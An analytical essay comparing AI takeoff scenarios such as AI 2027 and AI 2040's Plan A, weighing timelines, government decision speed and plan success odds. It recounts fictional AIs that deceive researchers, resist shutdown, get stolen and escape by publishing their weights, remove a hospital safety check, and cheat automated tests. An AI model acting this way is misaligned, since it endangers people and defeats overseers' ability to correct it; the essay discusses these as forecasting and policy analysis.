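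Courts can also undo a quick order. President Truman seized most of the steel industry on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, on June 2. At Safer-1's multiplier of 20, a legal fight of that length would span three years of algorithmic progress. The president in *AI 2027* has a firmer legal basis than Truman had, and the company leaders agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project. According to a footnote, the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted. The month in the table therefore depends on five chief executives accepting the deal.

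Treaties can also be agreed suddenly after a long delay. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban for years when their negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and finished a text in ten days, partly by leaving out underground tests, which would have required an agreement on inspections. New START, a nuclear arms treaty that did include inspections, took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to come into force. The treaty in *AI 2027* is agreed as suddenly as the test ban, but it requires far more intrusive verification than New START did. Superintelligent AIs write the text and design the verification, which could explain the speed, but the story doesn't show the US Senate taking any time to approve the treaty.

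The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the story's factory conversion is faster than any in history. It assumes that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than Americans did in World War II. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and was building about one bomber an hour by 1944. A fivefold speed-up would cut those roughly three years to about seven months, close to the story's five. The AIs speed up the work by watching every worker through a camera, explaining where each part goes, and staying on the phone with every supplier, but they still have to wait for machine tools to be built and shipped.

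### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

A government would want years before takeoff to train staff, pass laws and talk to China, and then as many months as possible during takeoff to make decisions. If takeoff starts later, the government has more time to prepare, but not necessarily more time to make decisions once takeoff begins.

In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything over the course of 2027. The story's range allows for a pace up to five times slower or faster, so this transition could last anywhere from 73 days to five years. A 30-day review would take up 41% of the shortest transition but less than 2% of the longest. Five years would include at least one presidential election and might give Congress time to write a law, while in 73 days the president would have to rely on whatever plans already existed.

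The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when work on it began, co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but it would give officials much less to plan around.

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives new dates for what the group calls an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

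Much of the change came from the time horizons that METR measures. A time horizon is the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4 months, which raises the growth over a year from about 4.5 times to 8 times. After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

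The update estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The story reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. If everything afterwards slowed by the same proportion, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become about 14. That assumption is very uncertain, because a trend from before AI automates research can't show how fast progress would be afterwards. However, *AI 2027* says in an appendix that a later superhuman coder would lengthen its takeoff forecasts too, since the delay would suggest that each step is harder than expected.

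The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported that the group had become somewhat more confident in them. In a July interview for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research.

*AI 2040* starts later than *AI 2027* but leaves leaders even less time at the end. On its default path, without the deal between America and China, superintelligence arrives in 2030, only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. That is only enough time for two consecutive 30-day reviews. A government on that path would need to use the extra years it has to prepare, about three more than the government in *AI 2027*.

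The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued at its current rate or rapidly accelerated. Covering all three makes sense for officials who can't tell which is coming, although a plan that suits slow progress could fail completely if progress is fast.

### Has AI research sped up?

Time horizons measure what an AI can do alone, not how much it speeds up a whole company's progress. A programmer who gets code instantly may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

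There is good evidence that AI has become more useful to programmers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reported that AI coding had advanced faster over the previous three to five months than the group expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But sales figures don't measure how much faster a lab's research is going. Kokotajlo also noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than he did, though he gave this little weight because many others expected it later.

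A lab's own rate of progress wouldn't settle the question either. The progress multiplier compares actual progress with the progress that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a lab's progress would have slowed to 70% of its old rate without AI, perhaps because the easier ideas had run out. If AI help kept progress steady, the multiplier for overall progress would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, even though a chart would show no acceleration.

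In *AI 2027*, the multiplier for algorithms is 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 by the start of 2027, so overall progress would be 25% to 50% faster than without AI. That gain could easily stay hidden. The multipliers of 25 or 50 that make a month of deliberation so dangerous in the story would be much harder to miss, because even at 25, a company would make a year of overall progress about every four weeks.

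Progress in coding could also give a misleading impression of progress in research. Researchers have to decide what to try next and work out what a result means, a skill that *AI 2027* calls research taste. The AIs in the story master it months after they master coding, because it takes longer to find out whether a research decision was good and there is less data to learn from.

A president can't learn from any of this what the multiplier is today. Officials mostly have to rely on companies for that figure, and even a company that wanted to be open could have trouble measuring it. Kokotajlo considers METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence, but by July 2026 the AIs had become so good at METR's tasks that the results no longer showed clearly whether the trend was speeding up.

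### The case for a slower takeoff

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* accepts that AI will become superhuman at coding between 2027 and 2035, but disputes how much that would speed up research. It mainly argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, and faster programmers don't give them more of it.

In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain has the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. It uses 6% of them to run 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder and 25% for the coders' experiments, which gives each copy 25 chips to experiment with. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to keep testing it at bigger scales. One of the reviewer's sources said a change to a model's design goes through 10 or 12 separate steps before it might go into the next big training run, and a step can take days or weeks.

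The reviewer compares two labs, each with 1,000 human researchers. One has 6 million chips for experiments and 33,000 AI coders, while the other has 5 million chips and 200,000 AI coders. The reviewer would bet on the first, and thinks a superhuman coder would make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. The speedup is 5 times in the scenario's takeoff estimates and 4 times in its story.

A smaller speedup from AI would give leaders much more time in the early stages. *AI 2027* takes five months to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that surpasses the best human researchers. Even if AI had only quadrupled the speed of algorithmic progress throughout, those five months would have produced 20 months of ordinary progress. The same progress would take almost 17 months if AI made it 1.2 times as fast, and nearly seven if AI made it three times as fast. Seventeen months is long enough for hearings,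 a law and perhaps a first agreement with China.

The AI Futures Project's multipliers already include the time that experiments take. In its scenario, 200,000 AI copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but bottlenecks limit the gain to fourfold. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, yet together they speed up progress by only about 50 times. The project expects multipliers above 25 to come mainly from better research taste, as AIs choose more informative experiments and learn more from each one.

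Both sides agree that experiments are a bottleneck, but they disagree about how far good judgment can make up for scarce chips. Better judgment could in principle make a lab ten times faster without new chips if nine in ten of its experiments are wasted, but could at most double its speed if only half are. The reviewer suspects that companies have already found many ways to waste fewer experiments, because they could have hired people to look for them. That is a stronger argument against superhuman coders than against superhuman researchers, who might notice improvements no human could. The reviewer also accepts that progress could become extremely fast once AIs are much better than people at thinking of research ideas. If so, leaders would have more time before that point but might have very little after it.

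The review also objects that no company would earn enough by 2027 to pay for so much research. It contrasts the story's $120 billion a year for the leading lab with OpenAI's expectation of reaching $125 billion in 2029. This objection has weakened. In April 2026, Kokotajlo noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had kept growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion.

### What faster analysis can save

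Imagine that the president's 30-day review consists of 20 days of staff analysis and 10 days in which officials read the results, argue and consult allies. An AI that does the analysis 100 times faster cuts the 20 days to about five hours. The review now takes

20 / 100 + 10 = 10.2 days,

which is about three times faster overall. An AI a million times faster would save only those last five hours. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, the shorter review would still span about 17 months of algorithmic progress.

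Officials also need time to check the AI's work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, even though Agent-3 isn't smarter than all humans. If staff spent five days checking the analysis, the review would take about 15 days, half its original length. Skipping the check would be quicker, but officials would then be trusting the advisor when a mistake mattered most.

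AI analysis would help most when leaders are waiting for facts or paperwork. An AI could find the legal authority for closing a datacenter, translate and compare treaty drafts, or work out how many inspectors a deal would need, and specialists could check much of this quickly. It would help less with a senator who wants concessions, a minister who has to choose between risks, or a foreign government that doesn't believe the analysis. If China's leaders had equally fast advisors, both countries could prepare their next moves sooner, so neither would necessarily have more time to respond.

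Kokotajlo similarly argues that AIs thinking at 100 times human speed won't produce centuries of social change in a year, because people will still think at their normal speed. He expects society to change at a pace between the human and AI speeds, since people would be talking to their AI assistants all the time. A government would probably also move faster than today's, but far slower than its AI advisors.

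Leaders could reduce the pressure by deliberating early. During a 30-day debate about when to shut down a suspicious AI, 90 days' worth of algorithmic progress happens if Agent-2 is the best system, but four years' worth happens if the debate is in September, when Agent-4 is already under suspicion. OpenBrain and the government do agree on a shutdown system in August, but they don't define what counts as suspicious, so they have to argue about it in October. An AI could have helped them in August by listing ambiguous cases for them to settle.

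Slowing the AI down, as Plan A does, would help with delays that no advisor can remove. Kokotajlo argues that aligning a superintelligence will take far longer than three months, partly because developers may have to stop and restart several times and a misaligned AI could hide its flaws until it's too late. He isn't sure even a decade would be enough. It probably wouldn't be with only human researchers, though vast numbers of trustworthy AIs might manage it in a few years. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an aligned system by January 2028, three months after the committee's vote. If Kokotajlo is right, a committee that voted just as wisely and quickly would still not have enough time.

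## Which assumptions produce which endings

When two stories share most of their premises but end differently, the premises that differ should explain why. Comparing the stories is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the author chooses the result as well as the conditions, but it shows what the author thinks a good ending requires.

### What the slowdown needs besides the vote

The two endings of *AI 2027* are identical until the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027. Both endings assume that Agent-4 is misaligned and that OpenBrain can't fix this with a little retraining, and the race ending follows fairly directly from those assumptions once the committee votes to continue. If Agent-4 had been aligned, continuing would have been much less dangerous, and OpenBrain would have lost part of its lead for little benefit by slowing down.

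The slowdown ending takes more luck. The vote is only the first of at least five things that have to go right:

1. The committee votes to slow down.
2. Researchers find convincing evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.
3. OpenBrain builds an aligned replacement within months.
4. America regains its lead over China.
5. The committee uses its power tolerably.

The fourth step is necessary because the third takes about three months, longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead. The president makes up the difference by merging the American projects.

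*AI 2027* gives no probabilities for these steps, so the numbers here are only illustrations. If each step had a probability of 0.5, all five would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 0.8 each, that rises to about 33% (0.8⁵).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, and they aren't. Some have a common cause. If alignment turns out to be an easy problem, researchers will probably both catch a misaligned AI and replace it quickly. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is a forgiving one, where every step has a 0.9 chance, or an unforgiving one, where every step has a 0.1 chance. Each step still has a probability of 0.5 on average, but the chance that all five happen is

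(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 30%,

ten times higher than before.

Other steps make each other harder. Each extra month of alignment work gives China another month to catch up. The merger that restores the lead also puts nearly all of America's advanced AI under one committee, which makes the fifth step harder. Multiplying the separate probabilities of steps like these could overestimate the chance that all of them succeed.

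The list also omits the step where Agent-4 is shut down without resisting. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the AI Futures Project's later story about competing AIs, admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when OpenBrain shuts it down. He thinks it would realistically find some way to resist. If the chance that it doesn't resist is also 0.8, the 33% falls to 26%.

A failure at any of the first three steps would probably end in an AI takeover, and a failure at the fourth could leave DeepCent's misaligned AI ahead. A failure at the fifth would leave people alive under a dictatorship. The AI Futures Project's introduction to *AI 2040* describes the outcomes of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". By that description, the slowdown ending is a failure at the fifth step, even though its committee governs fairly well.

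### Rival companies and an AI that fights back

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes several premises of *AI 2027*. It gives OpenBrain two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and has Agent-4 resist its shutdown. Smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, AIs more persuasive, and the American government somewhat more competent.

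The government gets an early warning because the companies, competing for customers and investors, release powerful AIs sooner. One of NeuroMorph's AIs removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. Congress then makes the companies hand over their best models for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. This happens by June, whereas in *AI 2027* Congress learns what is going on in October. Some of the government's competence therefore comes from competition between the companies, and an equally able government facing a single secretive company might have done worse.

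In October the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's AI, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the experts judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president has it shut down despite the risk of losing the race. The government then gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. Elaris uses 20% of its total computing power for alignment and control, compared with 3% at OpenBrain.

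None of this prevents Agent-4 from escaping, because it had already let Chinese hackers steal it before the tests began, and nobody in America noticed. After the shutdown it publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. America offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let inspectors search their datacenters for Agent-4, and gives close allies votes on the most important decisions of its Oversight Committee.

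In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but the aligned AI Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate. The AIs agree on a treaty that Consensus-1 will enforce. People keep Earth, while Agent-4 and its Chinese ally get three-quarters of space.

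Competence seems to help the government in the competing-AIs story recover from the escape, but Elara-3's alignment probably matters more. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the president could have followed the same procedure and given the country's computing power to an enemy. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, a less competent government ends up with most of space because Agent-4 does not resist being shut down.

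When more companies build AI, it becomes more likely that at least one AI is aligned, but also that at least one is misaligned. Suppose each company independently has a 40% chance of building an aligned AI. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 40% to 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 60% to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. Whether three companies are better than one depends on whether the aligned AIs can contain the others. The story treats this as uncertain, because misaligned AIs can break laws and act without asking permission, while aligned ones have the truth and usually human support on their side.

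The author was surprised that the story ended so much like *AI 2027*'s slowdown. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one where it served many nations' interests, ran into problems. The author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and can't tell whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. The author also found it hard to say whether the treaty would hold or collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

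### Different choices in 2029

*AI 2040* varies the government's decision more directly. A new American president takes office in 2029, when AI is about a year from automating its own research. The scenario follows Plan A at length and four alternatives briefly. Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, of what would happen if America seriously attempted each plan from early 2029. Lifland splits Plan C into two cases, with and without government regulation. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world.

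| Plan | What America does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
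| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| S | Seeks a global halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Under Plan B, the president merges the main American companies into one project and tells other countries to join or become adversaries. Those countries can't verify what America is doing with its AI, and cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and moving closer to war.

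Under Plan C, talks with China fail because America won't admit Chinese inspectors to its datacenters. The leading company pauses, but its rivals catch up, and the companies tell the president they could spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China. For the rest of the story, Plan C refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan D refers them to the race ending. Two of the five plans therefore use the endings of this earlier scenario, and *AI 2027* recommends neither.

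*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) defends keeping something like Plan C as a backup in case a global pause proves impossible. Alexander argues that the best time to use a lead is just before superintelligence, when the available AIs can help most with alignment research. How much safety the lead adds depends on who is ahead. One careful company with a six-month lead can use all six months, but two careful companies that are jointly two months ahead of a reckless one have only two months, and they have to stop together.

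Earlier estimates by Greenblatt (2025), who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, also link more time for safety work to a lower risk of takeover. Plan A provides ten years for that work, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C two to nine months. The estimated risk of takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort.

Lifland's Plan A lasts about six times as long as Plan D but provides 5,000 times as much safety work, a million researcher-years instead of 200. The risk of takeover falls only from 75% under Plan D to 28% under Plan A. He apparently expects some of the risk to remain even after an enormous research effort.

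*AI 2040* gives several people's estimates of the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and their disagreement about the technical premises affects these estimates about as much as the choice of plan does. According to Hamamoto, the estimates for Plan D run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt), a gap of 45 points, while Lifland's estimates for Plans A and D are 47 points apart. Under Plan A, all the estimates fall between 70% and 81%. So an official who can't tell whether Kokotajlo or Greenblatt is right about alignment has a good reason to prefer Plan A, because its success depends less on the answer.

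Avoiding takeover doesn't guarantee a good future. By Lifland's numbers, about 58% of futures that avoid takeover turn out great under Plan A (42 / 72), compared with 40% under Plan D (10 / 25). Under Plan D, companies could build loyal superintelligences and leave one executive or president in command of them.

All these figures are conditional on America attempting the plan. Plan D is rated the most likely, at 25–50%. If Lifland is right, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by about five points.

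Plan S is harder to compare with Plan A. The paper acknowledges that Plan S is simpler, so regulators who don't understand AI would be less likely to botch it. But it also stops work on more capable systems, so if the agreement collapsed, alignment researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A. The choice between the two therefore depends on how long a deal with China would last and how difficult alignment is.

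In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that convinces leaders to switch to Plan S, so the plan a president picks in 2029 may not be the one that decides the ending.

The comparison probably favors Plan A somewhat, because most of a year went into finding and fixing its problems. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through outside proposals as scenarios in nearly as much depth, and wants people to write more such scenarios, especially for plans that might compete with Plan A.

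### Speed and concentration in the European scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations varies the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, rather than a government's decision. Each of its five scenarios has two endings.

In the scenario called Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to cheat their automated tests instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, the new system is only slightly better. AI companies lose much of their value, but ordinary people get cheap, useful tools and have time to adapt. Nobody has to make a brilliant decision, because slow progress achieves much of what wise leaders achieve in *AI 2040*.

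In the other ending, the attempt succeeds. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases the weights of a similar model with protections against misuse. Governments decline to regulate, partly because open models are useful for public services. By December 2027 a research group has broken the protections, and criminals use the uncensored versions to attack companies and local governments. After these attacks, the United States, the European Union and China eventually ban the open publication of very large models. The AIs in this story have no plan to take over, and officials can understand the danger without an AI to explain it, but they don't act on the warnings.

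In a second scenario, Big AI, humans stay in charge of the AIs, but a few companies control the systems. In one of its endings, these companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. The White House in *AI 2027* has a similar fear about OpenBrain, but in Big AI the danger doesn't require superintelligence or misalignment.

The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) are less useful for isolating a single cause. The Plateau scenario also includes a trade war, an American recession and a shortage of investment, any of which could change the politics. CFG says that its two dimensions aren't precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions on them are approximate. The scenarios also aren't a fully independent check on *AI 2027*, because CFG sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including that one.

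Plateau's dates already look wrong. It shows progress flattening further by late 2026, but the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, according to Hamamoto. Progress could still stall later, with AI more capable than the Centre imagined.

### The assumptions side by side

In all the endings in the table below, people survive only if at least one leading AI is aligned or nobody builds superintelligence. Government competence matters mostly because it makes one of these conditions more likely. It isn't enough by itself. For example, the president's correct decision to shut down Agent-4 doesn't ensure survival. In the first Plateau ending, survival hardly depends on government competence.

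Detection has to be early as well as accurate. A week of tests would be fast enough for an AI that couldn't escape, but Agent-4 had escaped before the tests started. Better security at OpenBrain might have improved that ending more than a better test.

The effect of advice quality is the hardest to judge from these stories, because it almost never varies independently of the AI's alignment. Officials get honest advice when their AI is aligned and dishonest advice when it isn't, so a good ending could be due to the advice or to the absence of an AI trying to take over. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two governments that respond differently to honest advice. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the president hears that a deal with China is possible and races anyway, while in the story of competing AIs, American leaders take Elara-3's advice to negotiate. Both stories end with a treaty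 and Consensus-1.

| Assumption | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | Competing AIs | *AI 2040*, Plan A | Plateau, first ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast | Very fast after a short delay | Very fast until the treaty | Slowed by agreement | Levels off |
| Detecting misalignment | Warning signs, which quick fixes remove | Researchers catch Agent-4 lying | Ambiguous tests, after Agent-4 has escaped | Years of research and monitoring | Not a central problem |
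| Government competence | Low | Mixed | Fairly high | High, because the authors stipulate it | Ordinary |
| Leading AIs | One American and one Chinese, both misaligned | An aligned American one and a misaligned Chinese one | One aligned and two misaligned | Many, in several countries | Many, none superhuman overall |
| Advice to officials | Dishonest | Honest in America, dishonest in China | Honest in America, dishonest in China and Agent-4's host countries | Honest and widely available | Plays little part |
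| Ending | AIs kill everyone | People survive, and a committee holds power | People survive with a quarter of space | Aligned superintelligence in 2040 | AI becomes an everyday tool |

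## Are the fictional governments too passive or too capable?

Some critics of these scenarios say real officials would notice the danger sooner and do more about it, while others say no real government would behave as well as the ones in the hopeful endings. *AI 2027* is open to both objections because its American government does little for most of 2027 and then, in the slowdown ending, merges an entire industry in about a month.

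An unrealistic portrayal of government is a bigger problem in a forecast than in a recommendation. An implausible president makes a forecast like *AI 2027* less accurate, but the advice in *AI 2040* can still be good even if the people it is meant for will probably ignore it.

### Officials who wait for a leak

In *AI 2027*, even the leak about Agent-4 produces only subpoenas from Congress and protests from allies, with no law to control OpenBrain.

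Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks such scenarios leave out how much societies adapt. He points out that activists, academics and companies are already working on outside audits, safety cases and tests for dangerous abilities. He says that a few years ago people thought none of this would happen because the public wouldn't wake up. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that it knows nobody who thought so, and that it welcomes the progress.

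Krier's criticism of *AI 2040* applies more to *AI 2027*. With access to OpenBrain's internal models in September 2027, outside auditors could have examined Agent-4 themselves, and the government wouldn't have depended on a whistleblower.

In the MIRI critique, Max Harms expects real officials to be even less alert than the fictional ones. Harms is skeptical of stories in which a country suddenly starts paying attention to AI, and argues that even the release of ChatGPT taught most people only that AI is probably important, with few considering what that implied. Harms predicts that AIs in 2027 will lie to their operators and try to escape their datacenters while almost nobody except alignment researchers cares, and that the president still won't really understand the subject after being briefed. If Harms is right, nobody should count on a real government to respond even with subpoenas, as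 the fictional one does in October.

Krier and Harms could both be right, because Krier is describing specialists and Harms is mostly describing presidents and voters. A country could have excellent auditors and a president who never reads their reports. In that case, *AI 2027* would be right that the government does little with the evidence, even though it would be wrong about how the evidence reaches Washington.

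Some scenarios make a government passive on purpose. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. *AI 2027* tries to predict what governments do as well as what AI does, so the same reason wouldn't justify making a government too passive there.

### Stories that discourage action

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society, objected to *AI 2027* for a different reason. She argued that portraying a frightening outcome as unavoidable can make it more likely, because readers who think nothing can be done won't try to prevent it.

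Takeoff stories could have the strongest effect on leaders who are trying to guess what a rival will do. Suppose slowing down is worth 100 to a country if its rival also slows down and nothing if the rival races, while racing is worth 40 either way. If a leader thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down has an expected value of 100*p*, so the leader should do it only if *p* is above 0.4. Suppose leaders in both countries put *p* at 0.5, then read a convincing story about an unstoppable race. If their estimates fall to 0.3, both will race, although neither country's interests have changed.

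Some critics add that *AI 2027* is too favorable to America. The only superintelligence in it that turns out to be aligned is American, so keeping the world safe and beating China can look like the same goal. Vice President Vance, who had read the scenario, said in a 2025 interview that he didn't know whether America could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. The scenario may have made him more worried about China, though Washington was worried about China long before it came out. It may also be why he didn't dismiss the idea of a pause.

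*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it isn't an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events it describes won't happen. The AI Futures Project told readers in the comments on its article about scenario scrutiny that its top priority is being correct, its second is explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience, and influencing particular powerful groups is "maybe third." Another reader there accused Daniel Kokotajlo of acting with too little urgency for someone who expected disaster within a few years. He answered that others accuse him of panicking.

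Good intentions don't refute Huang's objection, because a story can do unintended harm. But the objection can't show that the forecast is inaccurate, since *AI 2027* would become more accurate if it did persuade leaders to race. Huang's argument is about whether publishing the forecast does more harm than good, which depends partly on whether readers also learn what they could do instead.

*AI 2040* partly answers this by giving readers something to aim for. In the example, a believable story about cooperation could raise both leaders' estimates from 0.3 back to 0.5, and both would slow down. But *AI 2040* also gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, which works against this effect.

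Even a hopeful story like Plan A can strengthen the expectation of a race. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario, challenges how it frames relations with China and expects other disruptions to matter more. Mowshowitz also dislikes talk of a race but thinks most readers would dismiss a scenario in which America and China trusted each other. Thomas Larsen says people in Washington already think in terms of a race. That is a reasonable defense of the opening chapters, but a weaker defense of the later ones, which could have shown politicians learning to talk about AI differently.

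### Luck, whims and authority

Harms calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope. Harms has written one too, for a research agenda on controllable AI, and asks only that authors label them clearly. The AI Futures Project says the ending makes optimistic assumptions, so Harms's remark about "wildly optimistic miracles" does little to weaken *AI 2027* as a forecast. It is a much stronger objection to citing the ending as evidence that a committee could save the situation in three months.

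Readers of the AI Futures Project's article on scenario scrutiny raised two problems that apply to every ending. Scenario scrutiny includes checking whether each government has a reason to behave as it does in the story. One reader thinks this check is useless for President Trump, because the reader attributes his tariffs and chip export policies to ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump's AI policy on television, the reader argues, America's interests would stay the same but its policy would change enormously.

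The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't assume leaders are rational. A plan is weaker if it works only when a leader acts against his own interests, but its author can still argue that this particular leader would do so. For a forecast, the reader's point is a reason to trust any single storyline less. Making the fictional president more erratic wouldn't help much, because nobody can predict which insult will matter. A recommendation, however, should not fail because of a single insult.

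The other problem is authority. A second reader points out that every detailed scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may give orders, who can overrule them, and who obeys without being forced to. If nobody in the real world has the authority to order a pause, a story in which someone orders one doesn't test the pause. This is a bigger problem for *AI 2040* than for *AI 2027*, because Plan A requires the government to do much more.

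### A wise president without the powers

*AI 2040* openly assumes that America chooses well. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes the deal with China. According to Hamamoto, the authors recommend carrying out Plan A and predict everything that follows from it.

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), objects that a stress test can't assume the political change the policy needs. Friedman imagines a president who has won election and is wise enough to choose Plan A, but still can't carry it out. Private companies own the laboratories and datacenters, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, states influence power plants and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

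Friedman's argument is about governments' abilities rather than their willingness to act. A government can be good at some tasks and bad at others. China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but much worse at independent audits and at telling foreigners the truth about military projects. America has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it can't direct companies as quickly. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the strengths of both.

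This criticism does damage the recommendation. Even if we assume a wise president, the plan still needs inspectors, a budget and a law that survives the next election. If these would take six years to arrange and the plan allows three, the plan fails.

Scenario writers' best defense is that writing out the story exposes such gaps. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from its authors' own drafts. They wanted America and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but when they wrote the scene, they realized that much of the technology for checking each other's compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash program to develop it and changed what they recommend governments do now. An essay that simply called for "a verified pause" could have hidden the problem.

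However, a crash program would be harder to carry out than to describe in a scenario. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists important verification work, including physical inspections and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. In the scenario, the world goes from immature prototypes to an almost complete count of AI chips in about three years. Scenario scrutiny has identified the missing work, but it can't show that engineers and officials would finish it on time.

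Friedman would begin with smaller measures: crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects, inspections of a few declared civilian sites, and concessions that either side can take back. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan still does a lot of good if governments carry it out partially or badly, and that a worse version could lead to a better one. If Greenblatt is right, Friedman's measures could be the first stage of Plan A. But they differ on whether it is safe to carry out only part of the plan. Friedman's hotlines can't do much harm if the rest never follows, but a country could end up worse off than before if it built vast new datacenters and the inspections then ended.

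### Would America ever do it?

The most common political objection to Plan A, and a simpler one than Friedman's, is that America would never do it. Mowshowitz responds by asking critics for an alternative, as he does with doubts about China. Kokotajlo says it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen.

Plan A's low odds are no objection if the question is whether the plan would be good for the world. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, says he first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was just very hard and that this was the best plan available.

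But the odds matter a great deal to someone deciding what to campaign for. Eli Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 25% for the race, 45% for a domestic slowdown law and 72% for Plan A. Suppose a year of campaigning could move one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A, or three points from the race to the domestic law. The chance of avoiding takeover would rise by

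- 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 points with the campaign for Plan A
- 0.03 × (45 − 25) = 0.60 points with the campaign for the law
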